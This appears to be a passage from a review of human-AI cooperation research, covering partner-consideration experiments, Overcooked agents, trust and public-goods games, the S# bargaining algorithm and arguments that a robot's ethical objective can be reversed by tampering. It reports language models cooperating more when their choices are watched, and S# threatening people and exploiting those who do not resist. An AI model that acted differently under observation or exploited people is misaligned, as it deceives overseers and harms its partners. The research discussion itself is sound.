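A larger study tested how people respond to partners that do or don't take account of their choices. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recruited 300 people online and analysed data from the 287 who gave complete responses. Each person shared a circular playing field with a computer-controlled partner. Targets worth up to 15 points drifted across the field, and a player clicked on a target to send their figure to intercept it. Each target could be caught only once. The aim was to maximise the team score.

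The field held at most 5 targets in one condition and 15 in the other. A caught target was replaced only when it would otherwise have left the field, so catching it did not make the next one appear sooner. When there were few targets, a catch by one player was therefore often a loss for the other.

All five partners used the same planner. It worked out every sequence of up to three catches, added up the points, giving less weight to later catches, and chose the sequence with the highest total. It changed plan only if a new one was at least 20% better, because people in pilot tests found lower thresholds erratic. The partners differed in a few rules:

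| Partner | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ignorant | Has no information about which target the human has clicked |
| Omit | Leaves out the human's target and any others she will catch on the way |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays out of the half of the field where the human is |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between catches for about as long as the human does |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but with target values inverted, so it prefers the cheapest |

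Ignorant drops a target from its plan once the person catches it, but it cannot respond to her choice before then. Suppose three targets worth 12, 8 and 3 points are equally easy to reach, and each partner plans one catch at a time. The table shows which target each partner would pursue.

| Human clicks on | Ignorant | Omit | Bottom-Feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 8 points | 12 | 12 | 3 |
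| 3 points | 12 | 12 | 8 |

Ignorant does the same thing in every row, so it meets the definition of ignoring. Bottom-Feeder also does the same thing in the top two rows, so an experimenter who compared only those would conclude that it ignored its partner. It mostly stays out of her way through a fixed habit, and responds to her choice only when she wants the least valuable target.

None of the five partners' scores includes the human's points. Omit maximises its own catch just as Ignorant does, but from a shorter list. Divide shortens the list further, and Delay changes only the timing. Only Bottom-Feeder has a different scoring rule. Reversing its values made it more considerate, because it left the high-value targets to its partner. In the shell game, a reversed sign made a helpful robot aggressive, because the sign applied to the human's outcome rather than to the robot's own gains,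 as in Bottom-Feeder. Bottom-Feeder is considerate only if people want the high-value targets. In a game where the person needed the low-value ones, the same rule would make it compete with her for every target she had not yet clicked.

### Equal team scores, unequal partners

Each person played a three-minute round with each of two partners at one density, then played with the same partners at the other density, where the partners had new colours and names. Mayer and colleagues recorded the points each player caught and how often the partner took a target the human had marked first. After each pair of rounds, people rated both partners on eight statements, chose the partner they preferred and explained why.

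At both target densities, Ignorant scored more points than any other partner, and people scored the fewest when they played with it. It also took the most targets from them. With up to 5 targets, people scored highest with Delay, followed by Divide. With up to 15, they scored highest with Bottom-Feeder, though the differences were smaller because there were more targets to share.

Most of this didn't show up in the team scores. With 5 targets, teams with Ignorant did best, with Omit teams close behind. With 15, teams with Omit were slightly ahead, but the gap was too small to count as a real difference. Ignorant gained roughly what its partner lost. A team score measures the pair's combined result, so it doesn't show whether one player did most of the catching while the other chased targets that vanished.

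People noticed, however. The table gives the share of all comparisons in which they chose each partner.

| Partner | Chosen with up to 5 targets | Chosen with up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |

Only about 29 people compared each pair of partners, so the gap between 67% and 65% is not meaningful, but Ignorant's unpopularity is clear. Bottom-Feeder fell from favourite to fourth when there were more targets. With more targets, only 16% of the people who compared it with Omit preferred it, and people rated it less competent than any other partner, including Ignorant. Collecting the poorer targets is useful when few others are left, but it looks foolish when better ones are still unclaimed.

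Omit did well on every measure. Its team scores were close to the best, and it got about two-thirds of the choices. In this game, then, taking account of the person barely lowered the score.

Mayer and colleagues found that people dislike a partner that doesn't know their target, but did not test one that knows the target and gives no weight to the person's interests. The Omit partner differs from the Ignorant one in both having this information and following a rule for using it politely. A self-maximising partner with the same information would leave targets that the person was sure to reach first, since chasing them wastes time, but it might hurry to those it could snatch just before she arrived. The information could therefore make it more of a nuisance.

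### What predicted people's choices

To find out why people preferred one partner to another, Mayer and colleagues treated each decision as a Boltzmann choice between the two. They modelled a partner's appeal as a weighted sum of measured features and estimated the weights from people's choices, with a small correction for which partner came first.

They report the evidence for each feature as a Bayes factor, which compares how well models with and without that feature fit the data. By their convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence that the feature matters, a value above 10 is strong evidence, and a value below 1/3 is moderate evidence that it doesn't.

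| Feature | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets taken from the human | 8,102 | 2.5 |
| Gap between the two players' scores | 7.1 | 272 |
| Human's own score | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Partner's score | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Crossings of the two players' paths | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When targets were scarce, people avoided partners that took theirs. At both target densities, they preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, and they minded scoring lower than their partner more than scoring higher, which fits Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion.

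Mayer and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that neither player's performance drove people's preferences. The Bayes factors for the two scores lie between 0.8 and 1.4, which by the paper's own convention is evidence neither for nor against an effect. The gap is also the difference between those two scores, so their effects are hard to separate in the model. People received a flat 5 dollars however well they played, and someone whose pay depended on the team score might put up with a rude partner that raised it.

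The game records predicted 62% of choices correctly, when guessing would get 50%. People's own ratings did much better, at 84% with few targets and 81% with many. With few targets, the best predictors were whether the person felt that they and the bot were a team and whether it had a similar playing style. With many, they were whether the bot was fun and easy to play with. Ratings of competence did not clearly predict choices in either case. The ratings predicted better partly because people gave them just before choosing, and someone who has already decided that she likes the green bot will probably say that it was fun.

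Unlike a team score, a person's choice between partners reflects everything that mattered to them, including things the researchers did not think to measure. But the choice only ranks the partners on offer, and it doesn't show why the person preferred one. People could have rejected Ignorant because it took their targets, because it outscored them or because it seemed hostile, even though it lacked the information it would have needed to be hostile.

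### High scores with little cooperation

The same gap between score and cooperation appears in agents that learn to play Overcooked, the soup-making game. In one example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes. A trained agent called FCP ignores this and adds onions, so the soups match no order and earn nothing.

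In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) try to count cooperation directly by recording a link between the players whenever one player's action makes the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. A link counts as constructive if the object contributes to the goal and the players aren't just passing it back and forth.

The study tested four trained agents with 36 students in two kitchens. In one kitchen, the student and the agent had to work together to make a soup, while in the other either could make one alone. The table gives the share of the student's openings, such as an onion left on the counter, that the agent did not use.

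| Agent | Cooperation necessary | Cooperation optional |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | 38% | 70% |
| MEP | 40% | 82% |
| HSP | 41% | 81% |
| FCP | 37% | 98% |

The correlation between a team's score and its number of constructive links was 0.81 where cooperation was necessary, but only 0.19 where it was optional. When the researchers paired agents with copies of themselves in the optional kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's pairs averaged about 10 constructive links and HSP's fewer than 2. A score is therefore a fair guide to cooperation only in tasks that one agent can't do alone.

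These counts are only indirect evidence that an agent ignores its partner. A person may put an onion down just to free her hands, and an agent that always takes the nearest onion would pick it up without responding to her. Leaving the onion may also be sensible if another is closer. But an agent that passes up 98% of openings is very unlikely to be evaluating each one.

When agents trained on the team's reward fail with new partners in Overcooked, indifference to the partner's success cannot be the cause. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) mixed situations that unfamiliar partners might create into an agent's training. They found that most failures with new partners came from the agent not having met such situations before. For example, an agent may not know what to do with an onion on a counter where it has never seen one. They conclude that the original game is not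 a suitable test of coordination with strangers, and they designed a new version in which wide experience is not enough to succeed.

Biswas and colleagues also added the number of constructive links, weighted by 0.3, to the training reward. In these preliminary runs, three kinds of agent formed more links and earned about as much task reward as before. The researchers have not reported whether people find the retrained agents better to work with.

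### The 2026 Overcooked study

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined scores and ratings with a test of whether the agent's actions depend on its partner. The agent, CECP, trained in thousands of computer-generated kitchens with partners of different skill levels. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires some ability to predict what its partner will do next.

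In the human trial, 73 people each played one short game with CECP and one with each of five earlier agents, in random order. Each person played in one of two standard kitchens. CECP had never trained in either, while four of the other five agents had trained specifically for them. Teams with CECP still scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent. People also rated CECP as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The scores and ratings agreed, as they had for the PIP agent in the burrito-making trial.

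These results could come from an agent that is simply a skilled cook and keeps out of the way, so Zhang and colleagues examined CECP's internal activity. At each moment of a game, they used a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether CECP's simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. It failed with CEC, an agent that had trained in many kitchens but only with itself. CEC had probably not picked up the information, though a simple classifier could miss something stored in a more complicated form.

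An agent may hold information without using it, so the researchers next tested whether CECP's actions changed with its partner. They ran 8,000 games with partners from the three stages and selected kitchen states that CECP had visited more than ten times with partners from each stage. They then calculated the mutual information between CECP's action and the partner's stage, which is zero if CECP acts the same way with everyone. They repeated the calculation with the stage labels shuffled 1,000 times. In all five kitchens, and for all eight trained copies of CECP, the mutual information was significantly higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

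In one of those states, CECP is holding an onion. The nearby pot contains one onion, a pot further away contains two, and a soup needs three. With a well-trained partner, CECP usually drops its onion in the nearby pot, since the partner will probably bring the last one. With a beginner, it tends to walk to the further pot and complete a soup itself.

This comparison is close to the definition of ignoring, with the partner's skill in place of her wishes or choice. It is not a full experiment, because the games leading up to the same kitchen state differed. CECP has a memory, so its own earlier moves could have contributed to the difference. Replaying one game and changing only the partner's moves would be a stricter test. The partners were also simulated, and the evidence with people is weaker. CECP predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of their skill loosely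 matched how much experience they said they had.

### Asking the person

Many researchers ask people directly whether a partner paid attention to them. *Moving Out* (2025), a study of people and agents moving objects together, includes statements about whether the agent followed the person's lead and understood their intention. *NestRL* (2026) asks people to rate how proactive and how adaptive their partner was on seven-point scales, to find out whether they can tell which agents were trained to adapt.

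People's ratings don't always show a difference between partners whose team scores differ. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study with 119 participants, the new agent earned significantly higher team scores than both agents it was compared with. Participants rated it significantly higher than only one of them on trust and on how smoothly the team worked together.

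Most such questionnaires are improvised, which makes it hard to compare studies. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two standard ones, tested on 409 people in three settings: a card game, a chatbot that checked facts, and a route planner for electric cars. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as that it made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's. People rate each statement from 1 to 6.

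Ninety-four students played the card game Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based agent modelled on human play, and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.

| Partner | Perceived cooperativity | Sense of being a team | Own contribution | Partner's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Learned agent | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

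The scales clearly separate the learned agent from the other two. The small difference in cooperativity between the human and the rule-based agent is less certain, because the researchers told players whether their partner was human just before the questionnaire. Players rated their own cooperativity nearly the same whoever they played with. Attig and colleagues suspect that this part of the scale measures how cooperative people generally believe they are, and advise caution in using it.

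The 14 cooperativity items agree closely with one another, but this doesn't show that they measure cooperation. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.74 with ratings of the partner's competence, so people may rate a partner as considerate because it is skilful. Attig and colleagues have not yet compared the scale with objective measures such as errors or points. The scale also gave consistent results for the route planner, which they included because it is a tool with hardly any agency.

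The cooperativity scale originally had a fifteenth item, on whether the partner could tell that the two of them had different approaches to the goal. It came closer than most items to measuring whether the partner was ignoring the player. The researchers dropped it because people were less confident about their answers to it than to any other item, and because it fitted poorly with the rest in two of the three card-game conditions. The players' uncertainty is understandable, because to answer well they would have needed to know what their partner would have done if they had played differently, and they saw only the games they actually played.

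## How people respond to cooperative and selfish machines

A person in a mixed-motive game can give a robot a low rating if she dislikes how it treats her. She can also reciprocate its behaviour, punish it or take advantage of it, so how well a scoring rule works depends partly on how she responds.

### Warmth, competence and score

The three experiments in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* used Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player therefore gains by taking every coin within reach, but the pair does best if each takes only coins of their own colour.

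The self-maximising agents learned to take every coin. Taking a coin of their own colour raised the pair's total by 1 and taking one of the other colour lowered it by 1, so when two of them played together the total stayed around zero. The prosocial agents, trained with a target angle of 45°, learned to leave their partner's coins alone. To vary skill separately, the researchers made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing about half of its moves with random ones.

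In the first study, 101 people each played 12 one-minute games with the four agents, earning 10 cents a point. They rated each agent's warmth and competence after every game, and after every second game they said which of the last two agents they preferred. The second study repeated this with 99 people and added 2 points to every payoff, so that nobody could lose points. In the third, 301 people each played one game with one agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

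People rated the prosocial agents as warmer and preferred them. Their ratings of the agents' warmth and competence predicted these preferences better than their own game scores did. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, the ratings reached 0.44 in the first study and the game scores 0.36. For the choice in the third study, the ratings reached 0.24 and the game scores 0.10.

At a given level of warmth, people in the first two studies slightly preferred the agent they rated as less competent. In the third, competence made no clear difference. The researchers had not expected this and leave it unexplained. Part of the reason may be that a skilful self-maximising agent takes more of a person's coins than a clumsy one does, and people did prefer the clumsy one.

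People may still have cared about points. A score from one minute of play depends partly on where the coins appear, so a person's impression of the agent may be a better guide to the next game. With the adjusted payoffs, a partner also earned the person 2 points whenever it took a coin of its own colour, so keeping a prosocial partner could be a selfish choice. As in the catching game, people rated the agent just before choosing, so the rating and the choice may partly reflect the same feeling.

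In written comments, people expressed anger at the self-maximising agents and some guilt about the prosocial ones. One player admitted, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy."

### A selfish robot on a winning team

In *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues used a public-goods game, in which each player can contribute to a shared project or pursue private gain. A person and two robotic heads formed a band that released five albums. Before each of the last four, every player improved either their musicianship, which made the album more likely to succeed, or their marketing, which raised only their own income if it succeeded. Three failed albums wiped out everyone's earnings. One robot always chose musicianship and the other always chose marketing.

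The players were 70 employees of an energy company. The researchers had secretly fixed the dice that decided whether each album succeeded. Every band had two failures and two successes before its last album, which succeeded for half of the bands and failed for the rest.

| | Team won | Team lost |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose the generous robot as a future partner | 21 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Would choose the selfish robot | 14 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
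| Rated the generous robot as more competent | No significant difference | Yes, 4.9 against 3.6 out of 7 |

People rated the generous robot as warmer whether they won or lost. They turned decisively against the selfish robot only after losing, although it behaved identically in both groups. After a loss, they rated its strategy 5.4 out of 7 for blame and their own 3.3. Yet 41 of the 70 had themselves chosen marketing at least twice out of four times, and nobody's choices could have caused the loss because the dice were fixed. If a robot adjusted its behaviour to people's reactions, those reactions would therefore do little to correct its selfishness as long as the team kept winning.

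### Meeting a robot halfway

Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) tested whether people adapt to a robot that adapts to them. In *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers*, 96 people played an investment game with a Nao robot. In each round, the person and the robot each had 10 units of money and decided how much to invest with a second robot, the banker. The robot's first bid differed from the person's, usually by three or four units. The robot then either moved close to the person's bid or kept its own, and the person could revise theirs. The banker tripled the total investment and returned a share of the result, minus the gap between the final bids, split equally between the two players.

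People cooperated in 48% of rounds with the flexible robot and 44% with the fixed one. Zanatto and colleagues conclude that people rewarded cooperation with cooperation and punished selfishness with selfishness, but a difference of four percentage points is weak evidence for this. The "selfish" robot gained nothing by refusing to move, because it paid half of the penalty. The scoring also favoured the flexible robot. If a person left her bid unchanged, the researchers counted this as cooperation only when the robot had moved its bid to match hers, which the fixed robot never did.

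For half of the participants, the banker returned 50–80% of the tripled money, and for the rest 0–30%. With the generous banker, people cooperated more with a silent, motionless robot than with one that talked and looked at them (52% against 43%). With the mean banker, they cooperated more with the talking robot (51% against 38%). Zanatto and colleagues suggest that people want a more humanlike partner when conditions are hostile. However, the banker also changed the payoff from cooperating. Raising her bid to match the robot's always increased a person's own earnings with the generous banker, whichever robot she faced, but lost her money with the mean one.

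In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a common measure of how strongly the payoffs favour cooperation is Anatol Rapoport's index:

index = (mutual cooperation − mutual defection) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

The cooperation index is 0.4 for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Seventy people played 20 rounds of the game with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot, half of them with an index of 0.6 and half with 0.2. In the first round, 28 of 35 people cooperated under the higher index and 20 of 35 under the lower one. Over all 20 rounds, the rates were 40% and 34%, which were not significantly different. Cozmo cooperated in a random half of the rounds, so people had little reason to keep cooperating. They were still more likely to cooperate just after the robot had cooperated, and 24 of the 70 believed that it was responding to their choices.

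### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People can easily exploit a robot that reliably cooperates. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and others reported that Americans were more willing to exploit a cooperative AI agent than a cooperative human. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of the same 604 Americans with those of 600 people in Japan.

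In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Each person played once, for money. The table shows how often second players shared when the first player let them decide.

| First player | United States | Japan |
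|---|---|---|
| Human | 75% | 66% |
| AI agent | 34% | 56% |

Distrust does not explain why the Americans took the 100 points, because the AI agent had already made the trusting move by the time they chose, and 83% had predicted that it would. Over this game and a Prisoner's Dilemma, Americans who exploited an AI agent reported average guilt of 0.7 out of 6, compared with 1.5 for those who exploited a human. In Japan, the figure for an AI agent was 2.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% of Americans cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI agent, while in Japan the rates were almost equal, at 41% and 42%.

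The Japanese results do not prove that people there treat machines and humans alike. The 10-point gap in the trust game was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence is better that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though only in the trust game. The points the AI agent earned also benefited nobody, whereas a real delivery robot or driverless taxi works for someone. The Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so people who now use AI every day might behave differently.

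### A self-interested algorithm that makes deals

The players in the trust game met only once, so nobody who lost out could retaliate. If the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperation can benefit even an algorithm that maximises only its own payoff. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues built such an algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), for repeated two-player games.

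S# starts by listing possible deals. To find them, it maximises

*ω* × own payoff + (1 − *ω*) × partner's payoff

for several values of *ω* between 0 and 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an *ω* of 0.1 produces a deal in which S# gets 0 and its partner 5. An *ω* of 0.5 produces 3 each, and 0.9 produces 5 for S# and 0 for its partner. Alternating between two of these adds further deals, such as an average of 2.5 each.

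The algorithm keeps five deals and prepares two strategies for each. One plays its part in the deal. The other also punishes a partner who breaks the deal, for long enough to make breaking it unprofitable. Suppose the deal is mutual cooperation and the partner defects once, getting 5 instead of 3. If S# defects in the next two rounds, the partner can get at most 1 in each. The partner then gets at most 7 over the three rounds, compared with 9 for keeping to the deal. The algorithm also has three other strategies, including one that learns to respond to the partner's past behaviour.

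S# then chooses among these strategies by its own payoff alone. It has an aspiration level, which is the average payoff it treats as achievable, and considers only strategies that could reach it. Every few rounds it updates this level:

new aspiration = *k* × old aspiration + (1 − *k*) × recent average payoff

where *k* is between 0 and 1. Suppose the aspiration starts at 4 and *k* is 0.8. S# tries to exploit its partner, who fights back, so it averages only 1 point a round. Its aspiration falls to 3.4 and then to 2.92, at which point mutual cooperation, worth 3, becomes acceptable. If the partner had given in, the aspiration would have stayed high and S# would have continued to exploit them. It is therefore a self-maximising agent, even though it uses the partner's payoffs to draw up its list of deals.

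S# can also exchange preset messages with its partner. It announces its plan and threatens to punish the partner for breaking it. It favours strategies that match the partner's proposals if those strategies meet its aspiration, but follows the proposals less often if the partner breaks them.

Without messages, the algorithm S# did better with other algorithms than with people. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms, and only this silent version of S# did well on all six measures of success. But when it played with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people often failed to cooperate too. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either of these pairings,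 because people more often abandoned a working deal or broke a promise. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

### The same algorithm on a robot

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, ran S# on a robot with a gripper and a screen for a face. The robot played a game with people in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. Three squares make the most valuable set, so a pair earns most when each player gets the squares in alternate rounds. This is risky, because whoever gives up the squares first has to trust the other to do the same in the next round. A safer arrangement gives both players a less valuable set in every round.

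Pairs of people who could not communicate mostly used the safe arrangement and never alternated, earning an average of 67 cents each per round. Pairs who could talk often alternated and earned $1.08. Two copies of S# often alternated even without communicating.

In one experiment, 45 people each played 15 rounds of a game with a robot. When the robot gave no signals, they and the robot cooperated in about 25% of rounds. The rate more than doubled when the robot stated its plans, showed emotions or did both. Stating its plans raised people's average earnings from 46 to 76 cents a round, and the robot's from 76 cents to $1.04.

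Whiting and colleagues tested whether people cooperated less with the silent robot because it was a robot. They had ten people play in silence with a human who was secretly following S#'s instructions. The results were similar to those with the silent robot. Rounds in which both sides lost money were significantly more common than between ordinary human pairs, and the participants earned about half as much. The group was small, but this suggests that people cooperated less mainly because of the strategy itself.

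Even when the robot and the person cooperated, they did not necessarily share equally. Across all conditions, the robot averaged 90 cents a round and people 61 cents. When it could state its plans, the robot proposed always keeping the squares for itself in 12 of 22 sessions, while people made the equivalent demand in 4. This happens because S# starts with a high aspiration and lowers it only when its payoffs fall short, so a person who does not resist gets a smaller share.

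### Does the robot need to count the person's payoff?

In the trust game, concern for a partner and self-interest can lead to the same action. Suppose a robot is the second player and gives the person's payoff a weight of *w*. Sharing scores 70 + 70*w* and taking everything scores 100, so the robot shares if *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

A self-maximising robot takes the 100 points if the game is played once. Now suppose that after each game there is a probability *p* of another, and that the person never trusts the robot again once it has cheated her. Both then get 30 points in every later game. The robot's expected total is

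sharing: 70 / (1 − *p*)

cheating: 100 + 30*p* / (1 − *p*)

Sharing is better if *p* is above 3/7, so with these payoffs an even chance of another game is enough to make a self-maximising robot share. Giving the person's points half the weight of the robot's own would also be enough.

The argument for giving some weight to a person's payoff is strongest when that person cannot retaliate. A robot car may never meet the same pedestrian again, and the bystander trapped behind a box has nothing to withhold from the assistant. People may also fail to punish selfishness, as happened on the winning teams in Correia and colleagues' study. Even in repeated play, a self-maximising robot gains nothing by offering a fair split to someone who will accept an unfair one.

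However, a robot that counts the person's payoff can be exploited. In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a robot that puts a weight above 2/3 on the person's payoff and picks the highest-scoring action always cooperates, so a partner who cares only about points should always defect. Some people do take such opportunities, including the Coins players who took a prosocial agent's coins and the Americans in the trust game. S# punishes exploitation, and its designers did not have to decide how much the person's payoff should count. But they did have to supply her payoffs, because S# uses them to find deals and to work out how long to punish. Both approaches therefore require information about what the person wants, which a robot may not have.

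Crandall and colleagues' results support the claim that repeated play with a self-interested, reciprocating agent can be enough for cooperation if the agent can communicate. They do not show that it is enough for fairness, and Whiting and colleagues' results suggest that it is not. A designer could combine the two approaches by keeping S#'s deals and punishments but choosing among the deals by a weighted total. With equal weights, the robot would start by offering 3 points each instead of trying to get 5 for itself. None of these experiments compared such a robot with S#.

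In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) suggest changing these possible reasons one at a time to find out which leads a machine to cooperate. They placed three language models in a simulated economy, where each model chose between packages of work that paid different numbers of credits to itself and to another model. In some runs, they told the model in its prompt that future partners would see its choices. This makes cooperation more useful for building a reputation, but gives the model no new reason to value its partner's credits for their own sake.

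GPT 5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more to other models when their choices were public, which suggests that they cooperated partly for future returns. Claude Fable 5.1 generally gave about the same whether or not its choices were public, and it treated most partners' credits as worth as much as its own. All the partners were AI models, and Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter how current models behave. An experimenter could adapt their test for a robot that works with people by telling the robot that it will never meet a particular person again and checking whether it still shares.

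## Does a robot that can help also become a robot that can harm?

People's reactions can influence how a robot treats them, but anyone who can edit how it scores actions can change that treatment more directly. In 2014 a BBC interviewer asked Winfield whether being able to make an ethical robot meant being able to make an unethical one. Winfield wrote two years later that the answer was of course yes, but that at the time he hadn't realised how easy the change would be.

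By then he and Vanderelst had run the shell-game experiment, in which changing one line turned an altruistic robot into a self-maximising or aggressive one. Vanderelst and Winfield used the result to argue that building helpful robots is itself risky. Set out as premises, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To help a person, a robot has to predict what she will do and know what she wants.
2. The same abilities can serve any goal, including harming her.
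3. The goal sits in a small part of the program, which someone can change without touching the rest.
4. Makers, users or intruders may change it.
5. Robots with explicit ethical rules therefore carry a special risk, which may outweigh the good they do.

The trials provide no evidence about how often anyone would tamper with such a robot, or about whether robots without ethical rules are safer.

### From support to serious doubt

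Vanderelst and Winfield published the experiments twice and drew different conclusions.

| | 2016 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who might corrupt the robot | Mainly unscrupulous manufacturers and designers | Manufacturers, users, support engineers and hackers |
| If the robot cannot authenticate its ethical rules | It stops working | It carries on without them |
| Conclusion | Build ethical robots, under governance backed by law | Serious doubts about ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots, even under strong governance |

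In his 2016 blog post, Winfield thought that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that with driverless cars we might have no choice. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he wrote that he was no longer sure, and he now used driverless cars as his example of where not to put ethical decision-making.

This change came from Vanderelst and Winfield working through the ways somebody could corrupt a robot's ethics, not from a new trial. A manufacturer might build in subtle unethical behaviour for profit, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. If the ethics settings are adjustable, a user or support engineer might choose harmful ones, on purpose or by mistake. They considered hacking the most serious risk, because one intrusion could change the settings of a whole fleet of cars.

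### How much a helper has to know

Some machines help people without predicting anything about them. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes machines that behave acceptably from machines that can reason about ethical problems. A car with seat belts protects its passengers, and a well-designed cash machine doesn't defraud its customers, but neither works out what it ought to do, and neither contains a model of people that someone could use to harm them.

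The shell-game robot did need such a model, because the right help depended on which button the human was heading for. But it did very little ethical reasoning by Cave and colleagues' proposed standard, which is how hard the ethical problem is for the machine. Their example is a system that estimates patients' blood sugar from video and offers insulin above a set level. The estimate is hard to make, but applying the rule is trivial. Similarly, the hard part for the shell-game robot was predicting where everyone would go, while its ethical task was just to keep one player away from one button.

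Cave and colleagues describe a healthcare robot that learns from examples when protecting a patient's health should outweigh respecting her choices. Its ethics would be too complex to write in one line, but if the robot finishes by ranking its possible actions, someone could still reverse the ranking.

The claim that helpful abilities can serve any goal is the best supported part of the argument, but its importance depends on the kind of harm. A car can run someone over without predicting where she wanted to go, so a better understanding of people adds little to that danger. It adds much more to the danger of harm that depends on trust. The aggressive robot could make the human lose only because she followed its advice, and people who are used to helpful robots have good reason to follow advice. Vanderelst and Winfield worry that increasingly ethical robots could lull people into a false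 sense of security.

### Is the risk special to ethical robots?

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack any robot. They argue that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" because a few rules govern their behaviour, whereas turning an ordinary robot into a weapon is much harder. They did not test this claim. A test would give programmers two robots, one with explicit ethical rules and one without, and measure how much work it took to make each harmful.

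The paper's own code gives a reason to doubt that building a robot to help is what makes it able to harm. The self-maximising robot also calculates a number for the human's outcome, but doesn't use it. Changing one line of code would therefore make this robot aggressive too, although its score isn't an ethical one.

Many planners that have nothing to do with ethics also contain a measure of what is good and bad for a person. Sadigh and colleagues' self-driving car was trying to make progress along the road, but it estimated a driver's reward function to predict when she would brake, and that function was such a measure. A robot that only assumes people will continue on their current paths has no such measure, and someone would have to write one before the robot could seek out what a person likes least. The weakness comes from combining a good model of the person with an objective that is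 easy to replace, so the claim of special vulnerability is more convincing when the alternative is a simple robot than when it is another robot that models what people want.

Leaving out the ethical rules doesn't make a robot safe either. In the example with the hole in the ground, a robot that considered only its own danger would have let the person fall in, even if nobody had tampered with the robot. A designer who leaves a person's outcome out of the score gives that outcome a weight of zero, which is also a choice about how the robot treats that person.

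Whether ethical rules are worth their risk therefore depends on how much harm an intruder could do with a robot that lacks them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot's ethical rules prevent 10 units of harm if nobody tampers with it, and that the robot causes 1,000 units if an intruder takes it over. Suppose also that an intruder is just as likely to take over a robot without the rules.

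| Harm an intruder could do with an ordinary robot | Ethical rules reduce expected harm if the chance of a takeover is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 2.0% |
| 900 | 9.1% |

If a robot without the rules would be nearly as dangerous after a takeover as one with them, most of the harm would happen either way, and the rules are worth having even when takeovers are fairly common. Vanderelst and Winfield do not estimate the chance of a takeover or the difference in harm, so their "serious doubts" are a judgement about both.

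Their 2018 conclusion applies only to robots that make ethical decisions, so it leaves room for fixed protections such as automatic braking. For a driverless car, this may be the most practical reading of their advice, though such protections work only in situations the designers foresaw.

### When there is no single line to edit

The one-line result carries over directly to any robot that predicts outcomes and then scores them, even if it uses a neural network to make the predictions. It doesn't carry over directly to a robot that follows a learned policy, because that robot's tendencies are spread over millions or billions of numerical weights and no single weight specifies the goal.

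Someone can edit the agent's training reward, but the edit works only after retraining and may have little effect. When Jiang and colleagues reversed the sign of the influence term in their corridor game, people's success with the agent fell only slightly.

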